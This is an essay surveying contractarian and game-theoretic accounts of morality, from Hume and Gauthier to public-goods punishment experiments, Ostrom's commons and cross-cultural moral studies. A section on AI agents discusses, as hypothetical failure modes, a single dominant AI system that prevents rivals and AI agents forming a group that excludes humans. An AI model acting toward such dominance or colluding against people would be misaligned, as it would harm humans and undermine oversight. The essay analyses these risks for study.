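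David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), doubted that cooperation had to begin with promises. Two men in a boat row together without promising each other anything, because rowing suits each of them as long as the other rows. Hume thought people came to respect one another's property in much the same way, as they gradually learned how inconvenient it was not to. But a thief in an honest town may gain a good deal, unlike a rower who stops rowing. Hume later imagined a "sensible knave" who keeps the rules except when it is safe to break them. Browne, in *Morality and rationality*, treats the knave and Hobbes's Foole as raising the same question of why a rational person should be moral when it isn't in their interest. Hume admitted that he had no argument likely to satisfy the knave. He could only say that honest people value a clear conscience more than anything they could gain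 by cheating.

Hume also described the conditions in which rules of justice are worth having, which philosophers now call the *circumstances of justice*. Goods must be scarce enough for people to compete over them, but not so scarce that respecting property means starving. People must be somewhat generous, but not so generous that they care as much about strangers as about themselves. They must also be roughly equal in power. Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak to resist us or make us regret hurting them. He thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice. Because his theory bases justice on cooperation, it has to explain kindness to the weak by sympathy instead.

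### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

David Gauthier tried to answer the Foole without relying on sympathy, conscience or the police. *The Incompleat Egoist* (Gauthier 1983) begins by distinguishing *parametric* choices, in which a person can treat the world as fixed while she decides, from *strategic* choices, in which she has to reckon with others who are trying to anticipate her. Suppose Jane wants to go to Ann's party, but only if Brian stays away. If Brian will go unless his father needs him to deliver pizza, Jane only has to estimate how likely that is. But if Brian wants to go only if Jane will be there, one of them will regret their choice whatever happens. Jane will if both go or both stay home, and Brian will if only one of them goes.

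Gauthier uses "egoist" to mean anyone who always does what best serves her own aims, which need not be selfish. He finds nothing irrational in egoism for a person who is alone, or for a shopper in a perfectly competitive market, who can't influence prices. But egoists in a prisoner's dilemma all end up worse off than they could have been. He concludes that the principle of always maximising is flawed, and that rational people who cooperate would choose by moral principles instead. On this account, a person who is alone, like Robinson Crusoe, doesn't need moral principles.

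John Rawls had also connected justice with rational choice, by asking what principles people would choose for their society without knowing who they would be in it. Gauthier points out that people who know nothing about themselves have nothing to bargain over, so one of them could choose for everybody. The bargainers in Gauthier's theory know their talents and circumstances, and each accepts only terms that benefit her.

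Gauthier's main book on the subject, *Morals by Agreement* (1986), presents morality as the constraints that such people would accept. They first have to agree on how to divide what they earn by cooperating. Suppose Ann can earn 20 alone, Ben can earn 40 alone, and together they can earn 100. Ann can demand at most 60, since Ben would otherwise do better alone, and Ben can demand at most 80. Each could therefore gain up to 40, but they can't both gain that much, so each has to give up part of it. Gauthier's rule, *minimax relative concession*, makes the largest proportion that anyone gives up as small as possible. Here each gives up half, so Ann gets 40 and Ben gets 60.

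Ben gets more because he started with more, so the result depends heavily on the starting point. Gauthier excludes anything a person gained by making others worse off, so Ben can't improve his terms by stealing Ann's tools beforehand. Koons (1994) criticises this starting point, and adds that larger groups face another problem because some members may strike a separate deal. Suppose three people can earn 120 together, any two can earn 90, and one alone earns nothing. An equal division gives each of them 40, but two could leave and take 45 each. No other division would keep all three together either, because every pair would need at least 90, which would require a total of 135.

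Once people have an agreement, they face the Foole's question of whether to keep it. Gauthier compares two dispositions. A *straightforward maximiser* does whatever benefits him most at the time, so he keeps an agreement only when that is to his advantage. A *constrained maximiser* is willing to do her part in a joint plan on two conditions. She must expect to do at least as well if everyone follows the plan as she would if everyone pursued their own interests, and her expected share must be close to what the fair bargain would give her.

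Gauthier's constrained maximiser is prepared to cooperate, but she does not always do so. In a passage quoted in Mintoff's *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (1993), Gauthier explains that she estimates how likely the others are to cooperate, and does her part only if she expects to be better off than if nobody cooperated. She will therefore defect against the Foole if she recognises him. Because her willingness depends on what she expects of others, she is closer, in Bicchieri's terms, to following a social norm than a moral one.

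### When constraint pays

Gauthier assumes that people are *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not infallibly. If dispositions were fully visible, constrained maximisers would cooperate among themselves and nobody would cooperate with the Foole. Programs that read each other's code are roughly in this position. The Foole would do better if dispositions were completely hidden.

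He gives a person who exploits a cooperator a payoff of 1, and the cooperator 0. Write u for what each gets if neither cooperates, and c for what each gets if both do, so that 1 > c > u > 0. The result then depends on three further quantities:

- **r** is the share of constrained maximisers in the population.
- **p** is the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
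- **q** is the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one will fail to recognise him while he recognises her, so that he exploits her.

In all other encounters neither cooperates. A constrained maximiser gains c − u when she cooperates with another and loses u when someone exploits her. She can therefore expect

u + rp(c − u) − (1 − r)qu

A straightforward maximiser gains 1 − u whenever he exploits someone, so he can expect

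u + rq(1 − u)

Her total is larger than his if

p/q > (1 − u)/(c − u) + (1 − r)u/[r(c − u)]

In Gauthier's example, non-cooperation is worth 1/3, cooperation is worth 2/3, and half the population is constrained. The first term on the right is then 2 and the second is 1, so p must be more than three times q. If constrained maximisers recognise each other 60% of the time, their prospects depend on how often they fall for a cheat:

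| Chance of exploitation (q) | Constrained maximiser expects | Straightforward maximiser expects |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.417 | 0.367 |
| 20% | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 30% | 0.383 | 0.433 |

The required ratio also depends on r, the proportion of people who are already constrained maximisers. With the same payoffs, it is 1 + 1/r, or about 2.1 if 90% of people are constrained and 11 if only 10% are, so the first few constrained maximisers would have to be extraordinarily good judges of character.

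Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that the argument works only for one person who joins a population of simple rule-followers. The formula treats r as fixed, but if everyone else is also choosing a disposition, r depends on their choices. With p at 60% and q at 10%, constraint is the better choice only if more than a fifth of the population is constrained. People who expect few others to be constrained would have good reason not to be constrained either, and their expectation would come true. So rational choice alone is not enough to bring a population to cooperate, just as the folk theorem does not determine which equilibrium players will reach. Cheats can also learn to look honest, which raises q.

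### Keeping an agreement when breaking it pays

Suppose that the trader really is a constrained maximiser, and that his partner saw this and sent her goods first. His disposition has now brought him all the benefit it can, so he would gain nothing by giving up his own goods. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh accepts that Gauthier has a clear case for acquiring the disposition, but asks how anyone can rationally do what he knows is not best for him.

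Gauthier answers that an act is rational if it expresses a disposition that it was rational to have. Derek Parfit argued against this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with the case of a man who is threatened by a robber and takes a drug that makes him temporarily mad, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug was rational, but the mad things he does afterwards are not. A useful disposition can evidently produce irrational acts, and sending the goods may be one of them.

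The two cases do differ, since the madman could have had the drug's benefits without doing any particular mad thing. The trader could not have had the disposition if he had been planning to drop it once the goods arrived, and a partner who could see such a plan would not have dealt with him. So the trader had to intend to send the goods when they made the agreement, but the Foole will say that the trader has no reason to carry out that intention now.

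Another way out is for the trader to change what he wants. *Coalition Dynamics as Morality* describes hypothetical agents who see that they are in a prisoner's dilemma, work out a fair bargain, and rewrite their own goals so that each cares about the other. Keeping the agreement then serves the trader's new goals, so he is still maximising. One reader of the essay replied that this sounded more like an unbreakable commitment, and that an agent should practically never rewrite its goals. Either way, the solution works only for agents who can bind or alter themselves, which most people can do only to a limited extent. Gauthier later gave up constrained maximisation. By 2013 he thought that rational people who deal with one another aim directly at an outcome that benefits them all, rather than starting from their own maximum and then holding back. The Foole would reject this account of rationality.

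Many philosophers also object that the theory gives the wrong kind of reason. Most people would say that the trader owes his partner the goods because he promised them to her and she relied on him, whether or not being the kind of person who delivers benefits him. A follower of Gauthier can reply that Gauthier's argument is about why people should acquire the disposition to deliver, and that the trader need not be thinking about his own advantage when he packs the goods. This describes many honest people fairly, but it still makes their honesty depend on how well others can read them. It seems odd that a person whom others can't read should owe less than everyone else.

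### What people owe to those with nothing to offer

If morality consists of the terms people accept for mutual benefit, it is unclear why those terms should protect anyone who cannot benefit others. Gauthier accepted that such a morality excludes animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities.

The *Shapley value*, a rule for dividing what a group produces, gives the same result. Each member gets the average of what she would add across all the orders in which the members might join. Ann adds 20 if she joins before Ben and 60 if she joins after him, so she gets 40, as under Gauthier's rule. Someone who adds nothing in any order gets nothing. *Coalition Dynamics as Morality* recommends something like this rule, and says that members who want more equality may ask their partners to take that wish into account, but that the wish is not part of game-theoretic morality. A severely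 disabled person then depends on some member with bargaining power who happens to care about her.

Defenders of the bargaining approach have several ways to extend moral protection to more people. Healthy people may become disabled, so they have a selfish reason to agree on insurance, although it gives them no reason to cover people who were disabled from birth. To include future people, Gauthier relied on the overlap between generations. The old need the young, who will later need those younger still, so each generation has a reason to cooperate with the next. That may protect a pension scheme, but not people who will live beside a store of nuclear waste that starts to leak in 500 years. They can offer nothing to those who bury it, and the generations in between have little reason to bargain on their behalf. Rawls's device, in which people choose without knowing who they will be, could help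 if they might turn out to be any of those affected. But that builds into the choice the impartial concern that Gauthier wanted to derive.

Raemon (2020), in *Morality as “Coordination”, vs “Do-Gooding”*, accepts that coordination and do-gooding are different things. People have selfish reasons not to lie to, rob or kill members of their own group, and similar though weaker reasons to spare outsiders they could trade with. They spare the powerless out of empathy or principle, and Raemon thinks a society can do much of this only after it has secured the first two kinds of restraint. One commenter wrote that do-gooding involves seeing that the world is full of moral patients, while coordination involves seeing that it is full of other agents.

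This division is plausible, but ranking the two parts is harder. In the comments on the post, Raemon considers it possible that lying to people one has to work with is worse than letting people one cannot coordinate with be tortured to death. Most people would take that as a sign that usefulness for coordination is the wrong measure of how bad something is. It is also uncertain whether societies help the powerless only when they have resources to spare. Another commenter wonders how far the movement to abolish slavery was one part of the elite trying to bring down another.

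The exclusion objection seriously weakens the claim that mutual benefit is the whole of morality. It weakens Hume's view much less, because he never thought that justice was all we owe. It also does not refute the narrower claim that mutual benefit explains promises, property and fair exchange.

### Moral codes that AI agents might discover

In 2024 the AI researcher DeLesley Hutchins applied this way of thinking to artificial agents. He assumes a group of agents who have different goals, can negotiate, and all stand to gain from cooperation. A moral code, in his sense, limits what an agent may do in pursuit of its goals without telling it what to pursue. A firm that wants profit and a conservation group that wants biodiversity can therefore follow the same code. An agent arrives at a code in three steps:

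1. It notices which actions by others help or hinder it.
2. It generalises from these cases to simple rules that others can understand and check.
3. It asks whether agents in general would do better or worse if everyone could act in that way.

The last step comes from Kant's idea that a moral rule must be one that everybody could follow. An agent that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and would kill anyone in its way, fails this test. So does a doctor who kills a healthy patient and uses her organs to save five others, because if doctors could do this, people would be too frightened to seek treatment.

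Hutchins hopes that good codes are stable equilibria, which agents could find by trial and error and researchers could look for in simulations. But his codes require agents to punish those who break them, and Boyd and Richerson proved that such punishment can stabilise almost any rule, so stability is a poor guide to whether a code is good. The third step therefore has to separate good codes from bad ones. It does this by asking what is good for the group, but his agents are selfish. He replies that a rule that benefits everyone is easier to get everyone to accept. That is true, but it gives an agent a reason to consider only those whose acceptance it needs.

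Of the ways Hutchins says his scheme could fail, the most basic is that only one agent might matter. An AI system powerful enough to prevent any rival from arising would have no group to cooperate with and no need for a moral code. He thinks this unlikely because several laboratories compete, each model has many variants, and millions of copies run at once with different instructions. The number of copies may be less reassuring than it sounds, because copies that share a goal have little to bargain about, and copies that reason alike might coordinate without communicating, as superrationality suggests. Hutchins grants that it is unclear whether copies count as separate agents, but he expects they would at least have a hard coordination problem to solve.

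Several of the other failures Hutchins describes occur when the conditions Hume described no longer hold. A person cannot flourish alone, but a country can, as Japan did for two centuries under the Tokugawa shoguns. AI systems need people as long as people maintain the data centres, and Hutchins expects the danger to rise sharply if the human share of the economy falls too far. Nobody can rule a large group of people without help, because a few ordinary people can overcome the strongest individual, but nothing similar limits the power of a state or an AI system. European settlers in the Americas had much more power than the people already living there and little interest in trading with them. Hutchins suggests laws that prevent any agent from becoming too strong, but acknowledges that such laws have proved fragile among humans.

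Hutchins also worries that AI agents may form their own group, since they can communicate with one another much faster than with people. Whether humans count would then depend on how the agents define the group in the third step. This is the exclusion objection, with humans in the position of Hume's weak creatures. Hutchins wants the agents to define the group as widely as is practical, but says he cannot derive this from first principles.

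### Schelling goodness

*Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (Critch, 2026) builds on agreement reached without bargaining. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people can often coordinate without communicating if each chooses whatever stands out. For example, two friends who must meet in Paris tomorrow but haven't agreed on a time or place will probably both try the Eiffel Tower at noon, because each expects the other to expect it.

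Critch turns moral questions into games of this kind. Suppose the members of a population are asked a question with two possible answers, such as "Is stealing good or bad?" They answer separately, each tries to give the most common answer, and they all know this about one another. The answer most of them would give is the *Schelling answer*, and an act is Schelling-good for that population if the answer is "good". In the "cosmic" version, the population consists of every kind of intelligent civilisation, so its members have no common history or culture. The verdicts hold only other things being equal. If lying is Schelling-bad, that counts against a plan that involves lying, but other considerations may outweigh it.

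His main example is stealing, which he defines as taking resources from an agent "capable of mutual coordination", without permission, in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. The argument goes as follows:

1. Any civilisation needs its members' plans and resources to be fairly stable, so it is easy to see why most would have some norm against stealing.
2. It is hard to describe a civilisation that could thrive while openly holding that stealing is good.
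3. Intelligent beings would notice this difference and expect others to notice it.
4. Since each is trying to match the rest, they would converge on "bad".

Much of the argument depends on Critch's definition of stealing, as he largely accepts, since he wants the first steps to be simple enough for anyone to find. The definition excludes taking food from a creature that can't coordinate with anyone. It also excludes what he calls stable predation or parasitism, where the victim's losses are part of a settled pattern. If a strong tribe takes a third of its neighbours' harvest every autumn, and everyone has long expected it, the definition may not apply.

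The first critic to comment on the essay thought the question was unnatural, because a civilisation that lives by raiding would ask separately about stealing from insiders and stealing from outsiders, and might expect agreement that the first is bad and the second is good. Critch replies that groups also belong to a larger system, which can flourish through trade or perish through conflict, so the same argument applies to that larger system. He concedes that if the question were whether it is *better* to steal from outsiders or insiders, the answer might be outsiders. His reply depends on the larger system mattering to the raiders, who may do better without one if they can take what they want from neighbours too weak to retaliate.

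Another critic described terminating coding agents (AI systems that write software) and reclaiming their computing resources whenever they went wrong. A civilisation made up only of such agents, all serving one central intelligence, might never think of stealing as a moral question. This critic suspected that humans find the question obvious because they have conflicting goals and cannot simply create reliable helpers. Critch answers that the definition supposes a population trying to answer this question, and doesn't claim that actual civilisations are doing so. This reply protects the definition but makes it less clear why the answer should guide anyone.

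He says that a Schelling answer is not the same as a moral truth, or even a description of how people behave. In some communities where he grew up, anyone trying to match the others' answers would have said that sex before marriage was bad, although most people were having it. His reasons for paying attention to the cosmic answers are practical. Agents who respect widely recognisable norms will have more potential partners and fewer enemies, and humanity may look like a better partner to any civilisation it meets. The last survivor of a catastrophe could work out the Schelling answer about cruelty to dogs without a community, but she would have almost none of these reasons to act on it.

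*Coalition Dynamics as Morality* expresses doubt that game theory contains one correct morality, so it offers only principles for the situations people usually meet. Even for those, it can't settle on one rule, because maximising the total benefit might mean sacrificing a few members, who would leave if they saw it coming. A coalition may therefore have to compromise between the good of all and the position of its worst-off member. How far it has to compromise depends on how easily people can leave, so those who can't leave have the least protection, although they may need it most.

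### Whether explaining a norm justifies it

Hume thought that self-interest first led people to establish rules of property, but that they came to approve of those rules morally because they sympathise with everyone who benefits. The origin of the rules is therefore different from the reason to approve of them. Someone who learns that promising survives because nearly everyone gains from it can endorse it for that reason, provided she already thinks that other people's gains matter. But learning that honour killings survive because each family fears its neighbours gives her no reason to approve of them, though it does give her a reason to be afraid and perhaps a way to end the practice.

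Gauthier wanted to avoid assuming that other people's gains matter. On his account, a norm is explained by the fact that it serves the aims of each person who follows it. If he had succeeded, that fact would also have been each person's reason to follow the norm. The example of the emigrating partner shows that the fact can explain a norm without giving everyone a reason to follow it. Critch acknowledges that his theory does not close the gap between what is and what ought to be.

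Some philosophers go further and argue that explanations of this kind undermine morality. To explain why people who can add are better at trading, we have to assume that their sums are correct. But we can explain why people who condemn lying cooperate well without assuming that lying is wrong. They would believe it was wrong whether or not it really was, so their belief is no evidence that it is.

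A defender of morality can answer that lying is wrong partly because it destroys the trust on which people depend. The explanation of why people condemn lying then includes what makes it wrong, and people who condemn it are responding to that, even if they are only dimly aware of it. This is a good answer for lying, theft and broken promises. It doesn't explain why tormenting the goat on Crusoe's island is wrong, because that destroys nobody's trust.

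## What studies of people show

Punishment can hold a group to almost any rule, as Boyd and Richerson showed, but only if enough people are willing to punish others at some loss to themselves. A selfish person would leave the punishing to someone else. Experiments and fieldwork can show whether people actually do this, and which rules they choose to enforce.

### Paying to punish strangers

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) had 112 students in Zurich play the public goods game in groups of four. The stakes were the same as in the worked example, with 20 tokens per player each round. The students played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what the others had given and could assign them points. Each point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for that round. One point cost the punisher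 1 token, and ten points cost 30.

The design removed the usual selfish reasons for contributing or punishing. Players never learned one another's identities, and the screen listed contributions in random order, so nobody could build a reputation. They also knew there would be exactly ten rounds, so selfish players, reasoning backwards from the last round, would never punish or contribute. Some groups stayed together throughout, while the experimenters reshuffled others after every round. The table shows the average contribution out of 20 tokens.

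| | No punishment, all rounds | No punishment, last round | Punishment, all rounds | Punishment, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups reshuffled every round | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Groups that stayed together | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |

The players in the stable groups played both with and without the option to punish each other. In the last round, 82.5% of them gave everything when punishment was possible, and 53% gave nothing when it was not.

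Many of these students paid to punish although it brought them no material benefit, and anger is a likely reason. In an earlier version of the paper, Fehr and Gächter (1999) reported that free riding made cooperators angry. They also described queues at American petrol stations in 1979, where drivers fought people who pushed in and someone shot one of them dead, probably without thinking about whether this would deter others from pushing in.

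Players mostly punished those who gave less than the average of the others in their group, and punished them more the further they fell short. In the stable groups, how high that average was made no significant difference to the punishment. Someone who gave 10 tokens could therefore expect heavy penalties if the others averaged 18, but few if they also averaged 10. Players enforced the standard their group had reached rather than a fixed idea of how much a decent person gives, as one would expect of a social norm in Bicchieri's sense.

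Punishment also uses up money. The stable groups earned more with punishment than without it only from the fourth round onwards, and the reshuffled groups only in the last two rounds. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) tested 360 versions of the game on 7,100 people, varying 14 features such as group size and the price of punishing. In the first set of experiments, covering 320 versions, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had but lowered a standardised measure of their earnings by 11%. The effect of punishment on that measure ranged from a 43% gain to a 44% loss, depending on the setting.

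In the *Science* version of their paper, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2026) found that whether players could communicate mattered about three times as much as any other feature. Longer games made punishment more useful only when players could talk. Players who can talk can explain what a penalty is for, which may not be obvious to someone who only sees tokens disappear.

People often choose groups that have sanctions over groups that don't. In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023) had 1,008 people in seven European laboratories choose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group whose members could not. In five laboratories, most players eventually joined the group with sanctions, where people gave and earned more. The same tendency was weaker in the other two.

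### Cities where students punished the generous

Most early experiments of this kind took place in the United States and Western Europe. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran almost the same game with 1,120 students in 16 cities around the world. Groups stayed together for ten rounds, and a player could spend 1 token to take 3 from someone else. Seven of the cities show the range of average contributions:

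| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

In five of the 16 cities, allowing punishment did not significantly change contributions. The reason seems to be what Herrmann and colleagues call *antisocial punishment*, in which a player punishes someone who gave as much as he did or more. It was rare in Boston, but in some cities players punished these people as harshly as they punished free riders. Students gave less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90).

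Revenge explains some of the antisocial punishment. Across the cities as a whole, players who had lost tokens to punishment in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next, although they could not know who had punished them. Some may have resented generous players for making them look bad. Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries where the rule of law was weak and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. There were only about 70 students per city, so the results are weak evidence about what Athenians or Omanis in general are like.

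They also leave some doubt about cause and effect. Students might punish the generous because generosity is unusual where they live. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* describes experiments that varied how many people cooperated and found more antisocial punishment when cooperation was common. This makes it more likely that antisocial punishment reduces cooperation than that low cooperation causes antisocial punishment.

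Andrews (2025), in *Who punishes?*, reanalyzed the 16-city data using the absolute amount each person gave. Antisocial punishment, by contrast, is defined by comparing two players, so someone who gave 5 tokens counts as a victim if the punisher gave 4. In 14 cities, people who gave more received less punishment. In the other two, Riyadh and Muscat, there was no significant relationship.

Penalties are a usable but unreliable guide to what helps the group. A newcomer who tried only to avoid them would learn to give generously in Boston but would learn almost nothing in Muscat, where giving more did not reliably prevent punishment. Most people would still say that the students in Muscat who punished generosity behaved badly, and this judgement needs a standard other than what the group punishes.

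Herrmann and colleagues conclude that punishment benefits a group only where strong norms of cooperation already exist. If they are right, punishment helps maintain a shared view of how to behave but does not create it. Laboratory studies may also overstate the benefits of punishment. According to *Punishment*, a review of this research, in most studies where punishment increases cooperation, the people punished cannot retaliate, and one analysis covering 18 societies found signs that studies with favourable results were more likely to be published.

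People's willingness to punish may also come partly from living in large societies. Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) cites a study of 15 populations, from Hadza foragers in Tanzania to wage workers in rural Missouri, in which people from larger communities were more willing to pay to punish unfair offers. Early humans may therefore not have punished strangers as readily as Zurich students do.

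### Herders who governed themselves

Garrett Hardin predicted in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) that herders who share a pasture will ruin it. He thought appeals to conscience would not help, because people who ignored them would do better and leave more descendants. The only solutions he saw were to divide the resource into private property or to have people agree to coerce one another.

Hardin also concluded that whether an act is wrong depends on the state of the system in which someone does it. A man alone on the American plains in the early nineteenth century could kill a bison, eat only the tongue and leave the rest without doing much harm. When only a few thousand bison remained, the same act would be appalling. On this view, some duties depend on other people, because the number of people determines whether an act does damage.

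In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom examined places where the predicted ruin had not happened. Her successful cases were mountain pastures and forests in Switzerland and Japan and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. The youngest arrangement was more than 100 years old and the oldest more than 1,000.

The anthropologist Robert Netting studied Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people. Its families own their fields and gardens privately but share the high summer pastures, the forests and the paths. On 1 February 1483 the residents signed articles setting up an association to regulate the shared land. A rule of 1517 forbade any citizen to send more cows up to the pasture than he could feed through the winter. Since a family's winter hay came from its own limited land, this capped the total herd without anyone calculating the ideal number.

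The village also made the rule easy to enforce. Herdsmen look after all the cows together and make cheese from the milk. Each family's share of the cheese depends on how many cows it sent, so someone has to count the cows as soon as they arrive. A local official could fine anyone who exceeded the limit and keep half the money, so he gained personally from doing a job that benefited everybody. All citizens vote on the village statutes, and owners contribute work on the paths and barns in proportion to their cattle. Netting reported that the winter rule was still in force in the 1970s.

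From such cases Ostrom drew eight design principles, which she thought the lasting arrangements had in common:

1. It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more contribute more.
3. Most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. The users, or people who answer to them, watch the resource and one another.
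5. Penalties start small and increase with repeated or serious offences.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Governments let the users organise themselves.
8. Large systems have several layers, with small groups inside bigger ones.

A Spanish farmer who stole water in a dry season might save his whole crop, and the fine would usually be a small fraction of what he gained. Yet Ostrom found that people in all these places mostly kept to the rules, so fear of fines cannot be the whole explanation. If a farmer is willing to wait his turn as long as others do, monitoring only has to assure him that they are waiting too.

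Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, checked the principles against 91 later studies. They scored each study from 1 (strong evidence against the principles) to 5 (strong evidence for them), and the average was 3.73. The nine mostly theoretical papers averaged 2.33, so the criticism came more from theory than from fieldwork. Cox and colleagues also coded 77 individual cases. For every principle, the cases that supported it, by succeeding with it or failing without it, outnumbered the others by at least two to one. The evidence was statistically weakest for the principle about layers.

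This is good evidence that the principles go together with success, but weaker evidence that they cause it. Neighbours who already trust one another may find it easier both to write good rules and to look after a pasture. Many of the cases also lacked information about some of the principles, and the coding relied on what the original researchers thought had happened. Still, the cases refute the claim that shared resources always end in ruin. Hardin later narrowed his claim to *unmanaged* commons in his Econlib encyclopedia entry, *The Tragedy of the Commons*.

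Törbel's successful system also put outsiders at a disadvantage. Under the articles of 1483, a foreigner who bought land in the village gained no right to the shared pasture, and existing members decided whether to admit him. Emigration helped keep the number of villagers down, which shifted some of the population pressure to other places. The first design principle almost guarantees that someone is left out. The foreigner could understand the grazing rules, and would have broken them if he had driven his own cow up the mountain, but he had no share in the benefits and no vote on the rules. His position supports the view that someone can follow or break a community's norms without full recognition. It also shows that a well-run system of cooperation may offer such a person little.

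### Seven kinds of cooperation in 60 societies

Pastures and irrigation channels are a small part of life. The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry has proposed that cooperation explains the whole of morality, in a theory he calls *morality-as-cooperation*. It uses game theory to distinguish several problems that people face when they live together, and predicts that people everywhere will regard the solutions as morally good. There are seven:

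- helping relatives
- helping one's group
- returning favours
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed resources fairly
- respecting other people's property

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested this on ethnographies, which are anthropologists' written descriptions of the peoples they live among. They took passages about ethics from the records of 60 societies and had readers note whether each behaviour appeared and whether people considered it good or bad. They found most of the seven behaviours in most of the societies. People considered the behaviour good in 961 of the 962 instances where a passage showed a moral judgement.

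The single exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where people admired a man who stole openly from others, because it showed he was not afraid of them. This is some evidence against Critch's argument that any civilisation would converge on "stealing is bad", though admiring open theft does not mean the islanders approved of theft in general.

Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the study in *Moral Universals* (2024). They compiled a dictionary of words associated with each of the seven behaviours and had a computer, rather than human readers, count them in passages from another 196 societies, making 256 in all. Again, most of the seven appeared in most societies and in every region. This method covers many more societies but is cruder, because counting words such as "brave" cannot by itself show whether the people admired bravery.

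The near-perfect score is impressive evidence that people value cooperation everywhere. It does not show that morality consists only of cooperation, because the readers searched the records for seven cooperative behaviours, not for every rule that people considered moral. A better test of the larger claim would be to collect all the moral rules in the records and count how many fit none of the seven types.

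Critics also complain that the categories are broad enough to include nearly any behaviour. The theory can count both standing up to a rival and giving way to him as cooperation, the first as bravery and the second as deference. Even the Chuukese thief fits, if one treats his boldness as a kind of bravery that outweighed respect for property. Curry can reply that the theory still makes risky predictions, since evidence that many societies despised people who helped their families or repaid favours would count against it. But the more kinds of conduct it classifies as cooperative, the less it explains why a society approves of one and not another.

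Another complaint is that the list is incomplete. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues treat purity as a separate part of morality, since many people condemn certain foods or sexual acts as degrading even when they harm nobody. Defenders of Curry's view may say that such rules help to mark who belongs to the group, which is plausible for a shared diet but less so for a rule about what people do in private. The list also contains nothing against cruelty to outsiders or animals. Many societies have not condemned such cruelty, and Curry's view does not require them all to, but people who do condemn it are surely making a moral judgement.

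### Hitting, pyjamas and the eldest son's haircut

Ethnographies record a society's rules, but usually not whether its members think they would still have to follow those rules if everyone agreed to drop them. The psychologist Elliot Turiel studied this by asking children. In an experiment he published with Donna Weston in 1980, children between 5 and 11 heard about one school that let pupils hit each other and another that let them take their clothes off. Most children thought the school was wrong to allow hitting, and that a child there still should not hit anyone. They were much more willing to accept undressing where the school permitted it.

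Turiel concluded that children distinguish moral rules, which concern harm, fairness and rights, from conventional ones, which concern matters such as dress and forms of address. On his account, a child thinks that wearing pyjamas to school is wrong only because a rule forbids it, and that a different school could have a different rule, but that hitting is wrong because it hurts. This closely resembles Bicchieri's distinction between moral and social norms, except that she classifies a rule by how people hold it, while Turiel classifies it by its subject.

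Larry Nucci found a similar pattern among Amish and Mennonite children in the United States. Most said that working on a Sunday would be all right if God had made no rule against it, but that hitting would still be wrong. The children grew up in strict religious communities that taught them both rules, yet they had not simply adopted the idea that every rule depends on an authority.

Later work challenged the link between moral rules and harm. In 1987 Richard Shweder, Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller reported on interviews in the Indian temple city of Bhubaneswar. Brahmin children and adults there thought it a very serious wrong for an eldest son to get a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father died. They did not regard the rule as a local custom that people could change by agreement. Turiel and his colleagues answered that the Brahmins believed the son was harming his father's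 soul. If so, they shared the American children's view of harm but disagreed with them about the facts.

Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias tried to rule out that answer in 1993. They told people in Brazil and the United States stories in which nobody was harmed, such as one about a family that eats its dog after a car kills it. Many participants, especially poorer ones, said the acts were wrong and would be wrong even in a country where everybody did them. When the interviewers asked who was harmed, some struggled to name anyone.

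People also sometimes judge a clear case of harm partly by the customs of its time. In 2007 Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues asked people about a ship's officer who whips a drunken sailor. Far more respondents accepted the whipping if it happened 300 years ago, when it was legal and common, than if it happened today. Turiel's defenders can reply that these respondents saw the old whipping as a lawful punishment and not as an assault. But in that case harm alone does not make a rule moral in people's eyes, and it also matters whether they consider the harm unjust.

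Turiel's finding that people treat some rules as binding from an early age, even where nobody enforces them, has survived these challenges fairly well. This is a problem for any theory on which people see morality simply as what their group expects. The children had learned the rule against hitting in a community, yet they thought it would still hold if the community stopped supporting it. Turiel's further finding, that the rules people treat this way are those about harm and fairness, fits American schoolchildren better than it fits everyone.

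### "What if everyone did that?"

Some acts do damage only if many people do them. In *The Logic of Universalization Guides Moral Judgment* (2020), the psychologist Sydney Levine and her colleagues asked people about a lake where everyone fishes with an ordinary hook. A new hook catches more fish, and the lake can support a few people using it, but the fish will die out if many do. One man starts using the new hook, and nobody else does.

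The experimenters varied how many of the others would have liked to use it. When few were interested, most participants thought the man was doing nothing wrong. When many were interested, participants judged him more harshly, even though he caught the same number of fish and did the same negligible damage. In that case, the fish survived only because his neighbours held back, and he was taking advantage of their restraint.

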